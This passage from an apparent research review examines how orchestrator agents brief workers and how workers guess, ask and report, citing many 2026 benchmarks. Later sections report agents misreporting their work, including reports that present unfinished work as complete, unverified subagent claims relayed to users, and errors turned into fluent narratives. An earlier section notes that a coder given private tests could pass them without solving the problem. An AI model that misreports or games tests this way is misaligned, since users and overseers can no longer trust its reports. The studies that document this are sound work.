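At step t, a single agent has 1,000 tokens of instructions and 400t tokens of transactions in its context, so its loss is 0.007 + 0.002t. That is a failure rate of about 1% at the first transaction, 5% at the 22nd and 19% at the 100th. Over L transactions, its total loss is:

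0.008L + 0.001L²

Now suppose a fresh agent handles each transaction. Every agent after the first reads the instructions, a 300-token note and one transaction, 1,700 tokens in all, for a loss of 0.0105. The handoff adds a fixed 0.02. The first agent has no note and loses 0.009, so the total is:

0.009 + 0.0305(L − 1)

The two totals are equal at L = 21.5, so a single agent is more likely to finish without error on ledgers of 2 to 21 transactions, and the chain of fresh agents is more likely to do so from 22 onwards. The single agent's loss at an individual step overtakes the chain's at step 12, but the chain needs ten more steps to make up for the extra loss from its early handoffs.

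Handing over after every transaction is also wasteful. When a loss of h per handoff competes with a loss that grows by a fixed amount at each step, the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about:

√(2h / growth in loss per step) = √(0.04 / 0.002) ≈ 4.5

If each agent gets five transactions, the point where splitting helps drops to 8. The table shows the chance of a perfect ledger, calculated from these formulas.

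| Transactions | Single agent | One per agent | Five per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 20 | 57.1% | 55.5% | 71.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

Anchan and Sen chose plausible values for these numbers rather than measuring them, and the crossover depends heavily on the values chosen. For agents that handle one transaction each, raising the handoff loss from 0.02 to 0.05 moves the crossover from 22 to 52 transactions. Halving the rate at which accuracy falls with length moves it to 42. If length has no effect on accuracy, splitting is never better. Tran and Kiela, like Ao and colleagues, reached the same result for an ideal agent. Models that handle long contexts better should therefore be able to do longer jobs without splitting them.

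As with the token sums, in the model a single agent that compacts its history gets the same benefit as a chain of fresh agents and has the same handoff loss.

A longer note loses less information but gives the next agent more to read. In the model, the note is the best length when one more token would prevent exactly as much loss as it causes.

On very long tasks, even small losses at each handoff make success very unlikely. A thousand handoffs at 0.02 each reduce the chance of success to about one in 485 million, even if every step is otherwise perfect. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment in which Meyerson and colleagues avoided this problem. Their system solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of about a million moves without error, using a fresh context for every move and several votes on each. Each handoff passed on the exact position of all the disks, which is everything the next move depends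 on.

Another theorem, by Tang and colleagues, shows that the advantage of multiple agents grows without limit as tasks get longer. It is often used to argue for dividing tasks, but Anchan and Sen object that it supports repeated attempts instead. In Tang's setup, several agents attempt every step, and a selector picks a correct attempt if there is one. No agent's accuracy depends on context length, no agent hands work to another, and the analysis ignores the resources that extra attempts use. The theorem therefore has little bearing on whether each agent should see only part of the task.

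### A test on ledgers

Anchan and Sen then tested their model on ledgers, comparing single-agent runs of gpt-oss-20b with a divided system in which each agent handled five transactions and wrote a note for the next agent. When a transaction released an earlier hold or reversed an earlier payment, the agent had to get the amount from the history or from a note.

The researchers measured the handoff loss by running 100 separate ledgers for twelve transactions and continuing each one in two ways. Agents that kept the full history got 5.2% of the following steps wrong, not counting percentage fees. Agents that started from a note of about 180 tokens got 2.0% wrong, because they had far less text to deal with. After allowing for that difference, the researchers estimated a loss of 0.036 per handoff.

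The model used this figure and the single agent's error rates at different context lengths to predict that splitting would start to help at 10 transactions. It also predicted each system's success rate on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. A system succeeded on a ledger if every transaction was correct and every note passed on the balance unchanged. Percentage fees did not have to be correct, because they inherit earlier errors in the balance.

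| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Divided system, predicted | Divided system, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The divided system outperformed the single agent at all three lengths, and every prediction was within 9 percentage points of the result. The divided system also reached the correct final balance more often, in 64% of the ledgers with 20 transactions compared with 49% for the single agent. At 100 transactions it did so only 10% of the time, which was still slightly better than the single agent.

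The result supports the model's account of long tasks, but only for one small model and one kind of task. Every ledger had at least 20 transactions, so the prediction that a single agent does better on short tasks remains untested. The crossover is also uncertain, with an estimated range of 6 to 27. Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis after all the runs were complete, so the close match is weaker evidence than a match with a forecast fixed in advance.

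The handoff loss is the weakest measurement. Its uncertainty range runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true value could be zero. The design of the notes helps explain why the loss was so small. A release or reversal never referred back more than twelve transactions, and the instructions for the note asked for the balance, every open hold, and the numbers and amounts of the last twelve transactions. The researchers could specify these contents because they knew exactly what the next agent would need. An orchestrator writing a brief for an open-ended job has to work that out for itself.

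## What the brief leaves out

In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the orchestrator could give its workers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker took this to mean the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The brief fitted either topic and left out who else was working on the question.

An orchestrator writes such a phrase with the user's request in its context, which may make it obvious which shortage the user means. The worker gets only the phrase, so the orchestrator has to work out what a reader without that context would need and add it. In Anthropic's system, the orchestrator had to get this right at the start, because it waited for each group of workers to finish and could not redirect them while they worked.

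Anthropic concluded that every worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Boundaries would have kept the two workers from running the same searches. The company described what can go wrong but did not publish how often its briefs failed.

### A test of who needs to know what

Benchmarks for delegation usually judge decisions other than what to include in the brief. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores whether an orchestrator delegates at the right moment and to the right kind of worker, but doesn't judge what its briefs contain. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested the briefs.

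Each of the 110 scenarios describes a project, lists 2 to 6 worker roles, and supplies 7 to 13 fragments of information in shuffled order. The model has to decide which roles should receive which fragments. The answer key gives each role exactly the fragments it needs to do its job, and the model's instructions include this rule.

In one scenario, five workers solve a mathematical optimisation problem. A theorist writes an analysis and a coder writes a program, each with a reviewer, and a dispatcher decides whose turn it is. Everyone except the dispatcher needs the problem description and is told to report difficulties to the dispatcher after each turn. The theorist's reviewer also needs the rules for reviewing the analysis, which the theorist must not have. The dispatcher gets only the rule for alternating between theory and code.

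Every scenario also includes a distractor, advice that may help the person writing a brief but is useless to the worker who receives it. One example is advice to use consistent names for the tags that mark the sections of a prompt.

The models did each scenario in two formats. In the assignment format, they listed the fragment numbers for each role. In the writing format, they wrote the briefs, and a program checked the text for words and short phrases that distinguish each fragment from the others. A brief had to contain at least 70% of this distinctive wording for every fragment the role needed, and less than 30% of it for any other fragment.

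A response passes only if every role has everything it needs and nothing else. With 12 fragments, a distractor and five roles, the optimisation scenario requires 65 decisions about whether to include an item. A model that got each decision right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 27% of the time.

### Results for 33 models

Sun and colleagues tested 33 commercial models on both formats, with two orderings of the fragments. The average pass rate was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 came first with 62.0%, ahead of two newer models from the same company, GPT-5.6 Terra (42.7%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (35.7%). Claude Opus 4.8, a strong coding model, passed 13.9%. Scenarios with more roles tended to be harder.

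The table shows pass rates for some leading models and the number of fragments they gave to roles that should not have had them. These wrong placements come from the assignment format.

| Model | Passed, assignment (%) | Passed, writing (%) | Distractor placements per 100 scenarios | Other wrong placements per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5 | 68.6 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6 | 24.1 | 38.2 | 1.3 |
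| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3 | 26.8 | 42.3 | 45.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26.8 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0 | 23.6 | 24.1 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 84.1 |
| Average of all 33 | 18.6 | 15.8 | 71.6 | 146.3 |

Sun and colleagues add the two kinds of wrong placement together and report the total per scenario as a leakage rate. The average model's rate is 217.9%, or about 2.2 wrong placements per scenario, and GPT-5.5's is 49.1%, or about one for every two scenarios. The rate can exceed 100% because one scenario can contain several wrong placements. If a model gives one role two surplus fragments and another role three, that counts as five.

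GPT-5.5's lead looks less clear when the distractor, a tip about tag names, is counted separately from the other fragments. In 220 assignment responses, Claude Fable 5 gave a role information meant only for other roles about 3 times, while GPT-5.5 did so about 103 times. The two models left out needed fragments at similar rates. Most of Claude Fable 5's wrong placements were the distractor, which would probably do a worker little harm, but under the strict score it counts as much as giving a worker someone else's instructions. In the briefs the models wrote, however, 1% of the fragments GPT-5.5 included were surplus, compared with 5.4% for Claude Fable 5.

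Some models did much better at assigning fragments than at writing briefs, for different reasons. GPT-5.4 passed 25.5% of assignments and 2.3% of writing tasks. Its briefs covered 95.6% of the fragments that the roles needed, but it put the distractor into an average of 1.7 briefs per scenario. Claude Sonnet 5's pass rate fell from 35.0% to 16.4%, and its coverage of needed fragments fell from 94.4% to 57.6%.

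A drop in coverage may be partly due to the scoring, since the program can mark down a good paraphrase. Human annotators agreed with the program on 712 of 716 samples, so such errors were probably rare, but a model that paraphrases more than the others could still lose more points.

### Missing background and misplaced instructions

The clearest example of a role getting too little context is when a model omits the fragment with the project's shared background. Sun and colleagues measured how often 27 of the models did this in the assignment format, where paraphrasing can't affect the score. The models omitted the fragment for 12.1% to 38.7% of worker roles and 17.3% to 44.9% of reviewer roles, depending on how the scenario arranged the roles.

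Reviewers lacked information they needed more often in nine of the ten arrangements. Sun and colleagues suggest that shared background is easy to mishandle because several roles need it, including some whose tasks seem less directly related to it. A reviewer who has clear criteria but lacks this background may be unable to tell whether the work solves the problem. In the retailer example, someone reviewing the cleaning worker's deletions would need Dana's message about the forty customers as much as the worker does. Without it, the reviewer could approve the mistake after confirming that the worker had deleted every order older than three years.

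A brief can also include information that it should leave out, which can change how a worker approaches its task. For example, if an orchestrator gives a coder the private tests that a reviewer will use to check the program, the coder can write code that passes those tests without solving the problem.

Models also confused roles with similar jobs. In one arrangement, one pair of workers produces a plan in one file and another pair produces a solution in a second file. The two fragments about these files share most of their wording, and they leaked to the wrong roles at rates of 23.7% and 26.6%. In some written briefs, the instruction to read a file was mistakenly inside that file, so a worker could see it only after opening the file, when it was no longer needed.

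Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to begin with hidden notes on which fragments each worker needed and why. None of their pass rates rose, though all three were already below 3%. More reasoning did not clearly help GPT-5.5, which passed 63.3% of a 30-scenario subset at medium effort and 53.3% at both low and high effort, a difference of only three scenarios.

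An orchestrator can also add details of its own. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found models putting unsupported information into the search queries they handed to workers.

### What a failed brief means

In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun and colleagues scored the briefs but never gave them to workers, so a failing score does not mean that a worker would have failed. Many of the surplus fragments might have made no difference. Giving every fragment to every role scores zero by design, yet Claude Code's forks work similarly.

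The answer key is also open to dispute. The five authors wrote it and checked it among themselves but did not measure whether outsiders would agree. For example, an engineer might reasonably give the dispatcher in the optimisation scenario a description of the problem, but that one addition would make the entire response fail.

In other ways the test is easier than real delegation. The scenario already divides the project into roles and puts everything a worker might need in a short list of labelled fragments. The retailer's orchestrator would first have to pick Dana's sentence out of a long conversation. The pass rates are therefore better evidence of how well models sort information than of how often real briefs cause harm.

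### Tracing a lost detail to its consequences

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) traces one kind of omission through to the finished work. In the benchmark, a model builds an AI agent for a business by interviewing a simulated customer, exploring the company's data and having the agent's code written. The model then submits the agent for testing on new cases.

In the researchers' own system, an orchestrator conducts the interview and delegates the coding to a worker. The worker sees only what the orchestrator writes in each brief. Each brief starts a new conversation, although files from earlier work remain available. The orchestrator has instructions to describe tasks clearly and include relevant context, but none to copy technical details word for word.

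The researchers focused on details that have to be exact. In three of the seven tasks, the finished agent receives documents as attachments, with the contents in a field named "file_data". The orchestrator's standing instructions include this name. The worker needs it too, because a program that looks for a different field name will find nothing. A field name is also easy to trace because it either appears in a text or doesn't, whereas a business rule can be worded in many ways.

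In one such failure, Claude Opus 4.8 built an agent to check commercial contracts against company policy. The orchestrator's brief mentioned an optional list of files and described the document text as "whatever is in the input". The worker's code looked for fields named "content", "data" and "b64", so the contracts never reached the agent, which scored 0.37 out of 1. In a sibling build, the brief included an instruction to decode the file data, and the agent scored 0.50.

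Srivastava and colleagues audited all 292 builds from their system that contained code, produced by seven models. They checked whether the code for the three attachment tasks mentioned "file_data" at all. For three tasks with strict rules about the fields in an answer, they checked whether the tests rejected at least half of the agent's answers for breaking those rules. They then assigned each failure to one of three causes:

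- **The orchestrator never obtained the detail.** The customer would have supplied it, but the orchestrator didn't ask.
- **The orchestrator had the detail and didn't pass it on.** The name was in its context but in none of its briefs.
- **The worker received the detail and still got it wrong.** The name was in a brief, but the code didn't use it correctly.

In 29 of the 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had the detail but didn't pass it on. All 29 cases involved the attachment field, so the rate was 23.0% among the 126 builds where this error could occur. Another 25 failures involved the required answer fields. In 19 of these, the orchestrator never obtained the field names, and in the other 6 the worker made a mistake, so none came from an omission in the brief.

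Of the 29 omissions, 24 occurred in the 42 builds of the contract-checking task, and only one in the 42 builds of a task in which the agent summarises customer calls. The researchers attribute the difference to where the field name appeared. The description of the call task repeated the name, but the contract task had no such section, so the name appeared only in the orchestrator's general instructions. A fact the orchestrator has from the start can therefore be less likely to reach the worker if it isn't in the task description.

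The true rate of lost details is probably higher than 9.9%. If the orchestrator passed on the field name only after the worker had written the code, the audit counted the failure as the worker's mistake. The audit also did not cover business rules, the customer's other answers or test conditions, which an orchestrator might leave out without making the code visibly wrong.

### How much the omissions cost

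Among the 42 contract-checking builds, the 24 that lost a field name scored 0.18 on average and the other 18 scored 0.44. Not all of this gap comes from the briefs. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name, and they produced 12 of the 18 builds that kept it. The models that lost it most often were the weakest. GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of its 18 attachment builds, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7 of 18 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 of 18. These models would probably have built worse agents even with perfect briefs.

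The sibling builds scored 0.37 and 0.50, a gap half as large, but they are only one pair. The scores on this task are also rough. In a model-run check by Srivastava and colleagues, only 28 of the answer key's 50 answers followed from the policy documents, although some of the discrepancies may be the checking model's own mistakes.

A comparison with ordinary coding agents gives better evidence that the handoff caused the omissions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost the field name in 4 of 18 builds when the orchestrator had to pass it to a coding worker. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, where the agent writing the code could read the field name in a file, never failed to read the attachments in 18 builds each.

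Srivastava and colleagues suspect that other lost context also lowers their system's scores, because Claude Opus 5 never lost the field name but still did better in Claude Code. The evidence is mixed. Claude Code led 59.1 to 44.7 when the instructions asked the model to build its own tests and improve the agent, but the researchers' system led 55.7 to 51.7 when the instructions didn't ask for this.

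A perfect handoff would not have prevented the 19 failures in which the orchestrator never learned which answer fields were required. The customer's opening request is also an incomplete brief, and the orchestrator has to ask for the rest. Claude Opus 5 obtained 65% of the relevant requirements, the most of any model, while people who built agents for the same tasks obtained 83%. When the researchers removed the interview and put all the specifications in the task description, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved in all four comparisons, by 6.8 to 19.8 points. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only three builds per task and no statistical test.

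## How workers act on an incomplete brief

A worker whose brief leaves something out can make a likely assumption, ask about it, look for the answer in the material it can access, or stop. The retailer's data-cleaning worker could assume that "remove everything older than three years" applies to every customer. It could also ask the orchestrator about exceptions, search the project's files for a rule on keeping records, or delete nothing and explain why in its report.

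*AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates assumptions an agent states openly from those it treats as fact. If the cleaning worker writes "I assumed there were no exceptions", the orchestrator can compare that with Dana's message. Otherwise, the orchestrator has no particular reason to check.

### Why plausible guesses go unnoticed

A crash or an unfinished task shows that something went wrong, but a plausible guess produces finished work that fits the brief. This is why a reviewer who hadn't seen Dana's message could approve the cleaning worker's deletions.

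In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 48 computer tasks. They wrote versions of each task that left out or blurred the goal, the inputs and sources, or the constraints. Five models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, and GLM-5.3) attempted every version in four agent programs. The researchers judged every attempt by the original requirements, including constraints that were no longer in the instructions.

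| Missing from the instructions | Completed (%) | Completed within the constraints (%) | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 76.5 | 106,900 |
| The goal | 13.8 | 12.5 | 119,500 |
| Inputs and sources | 21.0 | 19.4 | 166,000 |
| The constraints | 77.5 | 0.0 | 138,100 |

Without the constraints, agents finished as often as they did with full instructions, but every finished run broke a constraint. A test that measured only completion would have missed this. The tasks include tools whose use breaks the rules, and an agent that has never seen a rule has no reason to avoid those tools, so these violations don't show that the agents were careless.

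A wrong guess can also go uncorrected after the missing information arrives. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asks an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The agent assumes Apple and adds it. When the user later names Zeta Corp, the agent adds that too and leaves Apple on the list. In a delegated task, the guess can also spread beyond the worker. *Lost in Delegation* includes a case where the orchestrator adopted a worker's guess as its final answer.

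### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Some systems let the orchestrator send a worker more information after it starts. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models make much worse use of information that arrives late. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and split each one into short pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message, and the models had no warning that more would follow. In one example, the first message asks how long it will be before a boy is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

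Across 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, average scores were 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it came in full in one message. Rewording the instruction to split it into pieces explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when all the pieces arrived together as a list.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's better runs (the 90th percentile) with its worse ones (the 10th). Scores in the better runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still do the task, but not reliably on a single attempt.

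Models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their earlier answers when the real details arrived. Restating everything at the end only partly restored performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 with split instructions, 76.6 when a final message repeated every piece, and 93.0 with the full instruction from the start. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem. An orchestrator that finds a gap in its brief may therefore do better to start a new worker than to correct one that has already guessed. Laban's team similarly advises chat users to have the model summarise all the requests, then start a new conversation from the summary.

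Newer models still have the weakness, but to a lesser degree. When Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onwards, the average loss was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the test and found losses of 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. These losses are in points, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentages from Laban's team.

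Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the losses. They replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7 because the effect differed by task. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required calls to other software but fell by 13.3 points on coding, where earlier drafts may have been useful. Earlier replies therefore caused part of the losses, but deleting them all is not a good fix for every task.

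Training can remove much of this weakness. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models trained on such conversations recovered 75% to 100% of the performance they had lost on arithmetic problems, although the smallest model got worse at ordinary single-message tasks.

### How often agents notice a gap and ask

Chu and Shen's lookup task showed how much a question can save when the recipient knows what to ask. In practice, an agent has to notice that something is missing, possibly in the middle of its work.

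*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 database and software tasks. Each task has three to five gaps that an agent can't fill by searching or guessing, such as a missing definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". The agent could question a simulated person, who supplied a detail only when asked about one of the gaps. The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three attempts, the share of gaps it never asked about, and the share of its questions that were about none of the gaps.

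| Model | Tasks | Passed with full information (%) | Passed when it had to ask (%) | Gaps missed (%) | Needless questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 38.8 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 40.8 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 77.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0 | 5.3 | 86.0 | 44.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1 | 9.4 | 65.4 | 73.7 |
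| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7 | 5.3 | 63.8 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3 | 1.3 | 73.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3 | 2.0 | 76.5 | 43.5 |

The pass rates are low partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. If a model resolved each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts and would have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to Claude Opus 4.6's result on the database tasks. The share of missed gaps better measures how well the models noticed what was missing.

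Most gaps became visible only after work had begun. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the task description but no access to the database or the business documents, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that can ask questions only before it starts work would therefore miss many gaps unless it can inspect the materials first. In the software development tests in *SWE-Clar* (2026), the agent inspects the client's materials and decides after each reply whether to ask more, but it gets no further guidance once development begins.

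Models did better when the gaps in the brief were simpler. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) deleted one or two details from tasks that models could already solve, then ran each task with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. On 100 tool-use tasks, access to the question tool raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 47% to 78%, GPT-5.2's from 42% to 74% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 44% to 65%. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 73% and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. Across all the task sets, a model judge found that GPT-5.2 had asked too much in 38% of the runs where it asked anything.

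Questions can also come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of runs on incomplete office tasks, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of runs, and its first question came 50% of the way through on average. By then, an agent may have done a good deal of work based on a guess.

The newest models still rarely ask questions in some settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8% and every other model in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% a requirement already in the request and 23% no requirement at all. Some of the 53% were reasonable, because some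 users had asked to review actions before the agent took them.

Whether an agent asks for clarification also depends on what is missing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4 on 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code, each worded in 32 ways. When the instruction named its target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and went no further than necessary. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", the figure was 8.6%. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but they still acted in 36% to 81% of the vaguest cases, depending on the model and software. They acted almost as often on shared production systems as on contained ones.

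Ji and colleagues explain that when a target is unclear, the agent can see several candidates and ask which one the user means. A missing constraint gives the agent no such prompt to ask. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues estimated how much success would have risen if every question had led to full instructions. The gain was 24.1 points when the goal was missing but only 3.2 when the constraints were, which implies that agents asked in roughly 4% of the runs without constraints. The retailer's cleaning worker has no prompt to ask either, since nothing in its brief suggests that any customer is an exception.

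### Workers with no way to ask

A worker that asks no questions may still have noticed the gap in its brief, because many workers, including Claude Code's, have no way to ask. In *DecisionBench* (2026), the agent that receives a task sees only the written description and returns only a final response. In *LHAW*, Claude Opus 4.5 asked questions in 73% of the tool-use runs when it had a tool for doing so. Without the tool, the same model could not ask about the same tasks.

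The surrounding software also affects how often a model asks questions when it can. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Codex-5.1-mini asked questions in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, another coding agent, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action, but did not test this. In *AM-Bench*, one of the four agent programs produced questions in 26.6% of incomplete runs, while the other three produced them in 8.5% to 10.7%.

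Instructions also affect how often a worker asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive. The model asked 266 questions in 300 runs with the waiting user and 124 with the executive. Access to a tool for asking questions raised its partial-credit score by 25.6 points with the waiting user and by 16.7 points with the executive.

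Lack of permission to ask explains only part of the problem, since the models in *HiL-Bench* could ask freely and still missed 39% to 86% of the gaps. All these tests used simulated people rather than orchestrators. Asking an orchestrator doesn't interrupt anyone, so a worker could reasonably ask more often than an agent that has to ask a person. A worker that can't ask during its task can still stop early and put its question in its report. Ding and colleagues instruct their orchestrator to resume, where possible, a worker that already has relevant context, so that worker wouldn't have to start over.

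### Finding the missing context

Sometimes a worker can recover what the brief omitted, especially in a code repository, where existing code and tests show much of what a change requires. On 100 incomplete software tasks in *LHAW*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 79% without asking anyone, compared with 96% on the complete versions. Giving it a tool for asking questions did not improve its pass rate. *LHAW* deliberately included 35 tasks where agents could reliably infer the missing detail, which partly explains this result. On the same 100 tasks, asking raised GPT-5.2's pass rate from 69% to 91%.

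Recovery was rarer in office work. Among 215 incomplete versions of tasks in a simulated company, agents always failed on 146, sometimes succeeded on 54 and reliably succeeded on 15. Pu and colleagues favored deleting details that looked important and hard to guess, so these tasks are harder than a typical incomplete brief. Recovery also depended on the kind of detail missing. Without asking for it, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 91.7% of the tool-use tasks when the missing detail was background knowledge, but 36.7% when it was a rule or threshold.

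Workers use more tokens when they have to search for missing context. In *AM-Bench*, agents whose instructions omitted the inputs and sources used 55% more tokens than agents with full instructions, and agents whose instructions described them vaguely used 69% more. They still succeeded in only 19.4% and 27.8% of runs, respectively. Each run had a five-minute limit, so some searches might have succeeded with more time.

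Agents can also overlook information that is available. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) checked how much of the information needed for a code change appeared in agents' traces. The agents covered the purpose and scope of the change best. Across six models, coverage of how the code was organised averaged only 54.2% for Claude Code and 42.0% for Codex.

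Searching can make a wrong guess more convincing. In Ji and colleagues' maintenance tasks, agents often found an object that seemed to fit the vague description and acted on it without checking that it was the right one. More searching also doesn't necessarily make agents more cautious. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) withheld a record that agents needed before they could properly act. When the researchers added irrelevant material, the agents made about one more look-up per task but showed no clear change in how often they acted anyway.

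The hardest missing facts to recover are those that only another person or agent has. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone assistants on tasks where some missing details are in the user's history and others are known only to the user. By default, the best assistant asked about only 44.3% of the details that only the user knew.

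## What the report back hides

*Lost in Delegation* describes an orchestrator that gave a worker's guess, the year 1913, as its final answer. The question was about *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, but the orchestrator asked the worker for a film with that title. The worker's search results pointed to the novel three times, but the orchestrator received only the worker's answer, not the results.

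Most orchestrators, like Claude Code's, receive a worker's final message without the record of the work behind it. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but it also leaves out failed attempts, uncertainties and sources unless the worker writes them down.

In the retailer example, suppose the cleaning worker finishes its deletion first. The second worker, which doesn't know about the deletion, finds no orders more than three years old, assumes that the shop opened three years ago, and tells the orchestrator that the five-year sales report is complete. If it had added "I found no orders from the first two years", the orchestrator could have connected the missing orders with the deletion it ordered.

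### Evidence that no agent acts on

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined where errors enter long tasks. In 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all failed runs. Contradictions are easier to spot for a researcher who already knows what went wrong, and the figures don't distinguish evidence an agent ignored from evidence it never received in a handoff.

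*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 1,430 traces in which agents mishandled evidence or tool output. In 300 of them, a relevant result was available but the agents ignored it, left it out of their discussion or didn't share it with those who needed it. Agents misread a result in only 14.

Failures of this kind rarely produce an error message. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified failures in multi-agent systems running on small models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. About three quarters were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible answer with missing or wrong content. The rest were mostly empty answers, crashes and timeouts. Single agents also give plausible wrong answers, so this figure doesn't show that delegation caused the silent failures.

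### Reports that overstate the work

A report can also mislead through what it includes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected claims in agents' reports that the record of their work didn't support. Of these claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated how well the task had gone, and 110 of the 235 presented unfinished work as complete.

One agent had to make a database create the same indexes, which speed up searches, for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the indexes for tables with certain kinds of key. Another agent said a program would start without hanging, although its test had not used the program's actual services. An orchestrator that reads only such a report can't tell which statements the worker tested and which it inferred.

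A subagent's overstated claims can then reach the user. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes how hard such failures are to catch in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. The system has 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks, yet people reading its output discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures. Wu considers failures most dangerous when the model turned an error into fluent, believable text for the user. The evidence comes from a single system.

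Many misleading reports do little lasting damage. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. Most misunderstandings in those sessions, including those about progress, wasted developers' effort and reduced their trust rather than causing damage. But when a misunderstanding was visibly resolved, the user usually had to correct the agent explicitly. In a delegated system, the orchestrator would have to make that correction, usually with only the report as evidence.

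### A test of delegated web searches

*Lost in Delegation* measured the whole exchange, from brief to report, on questions that are easy to divide. Each question asked for up to five independent facts of the same kind: the release years of books, the ages at which Nobel laureates received the prize, countries' economic growth rates, or the launch years of products.

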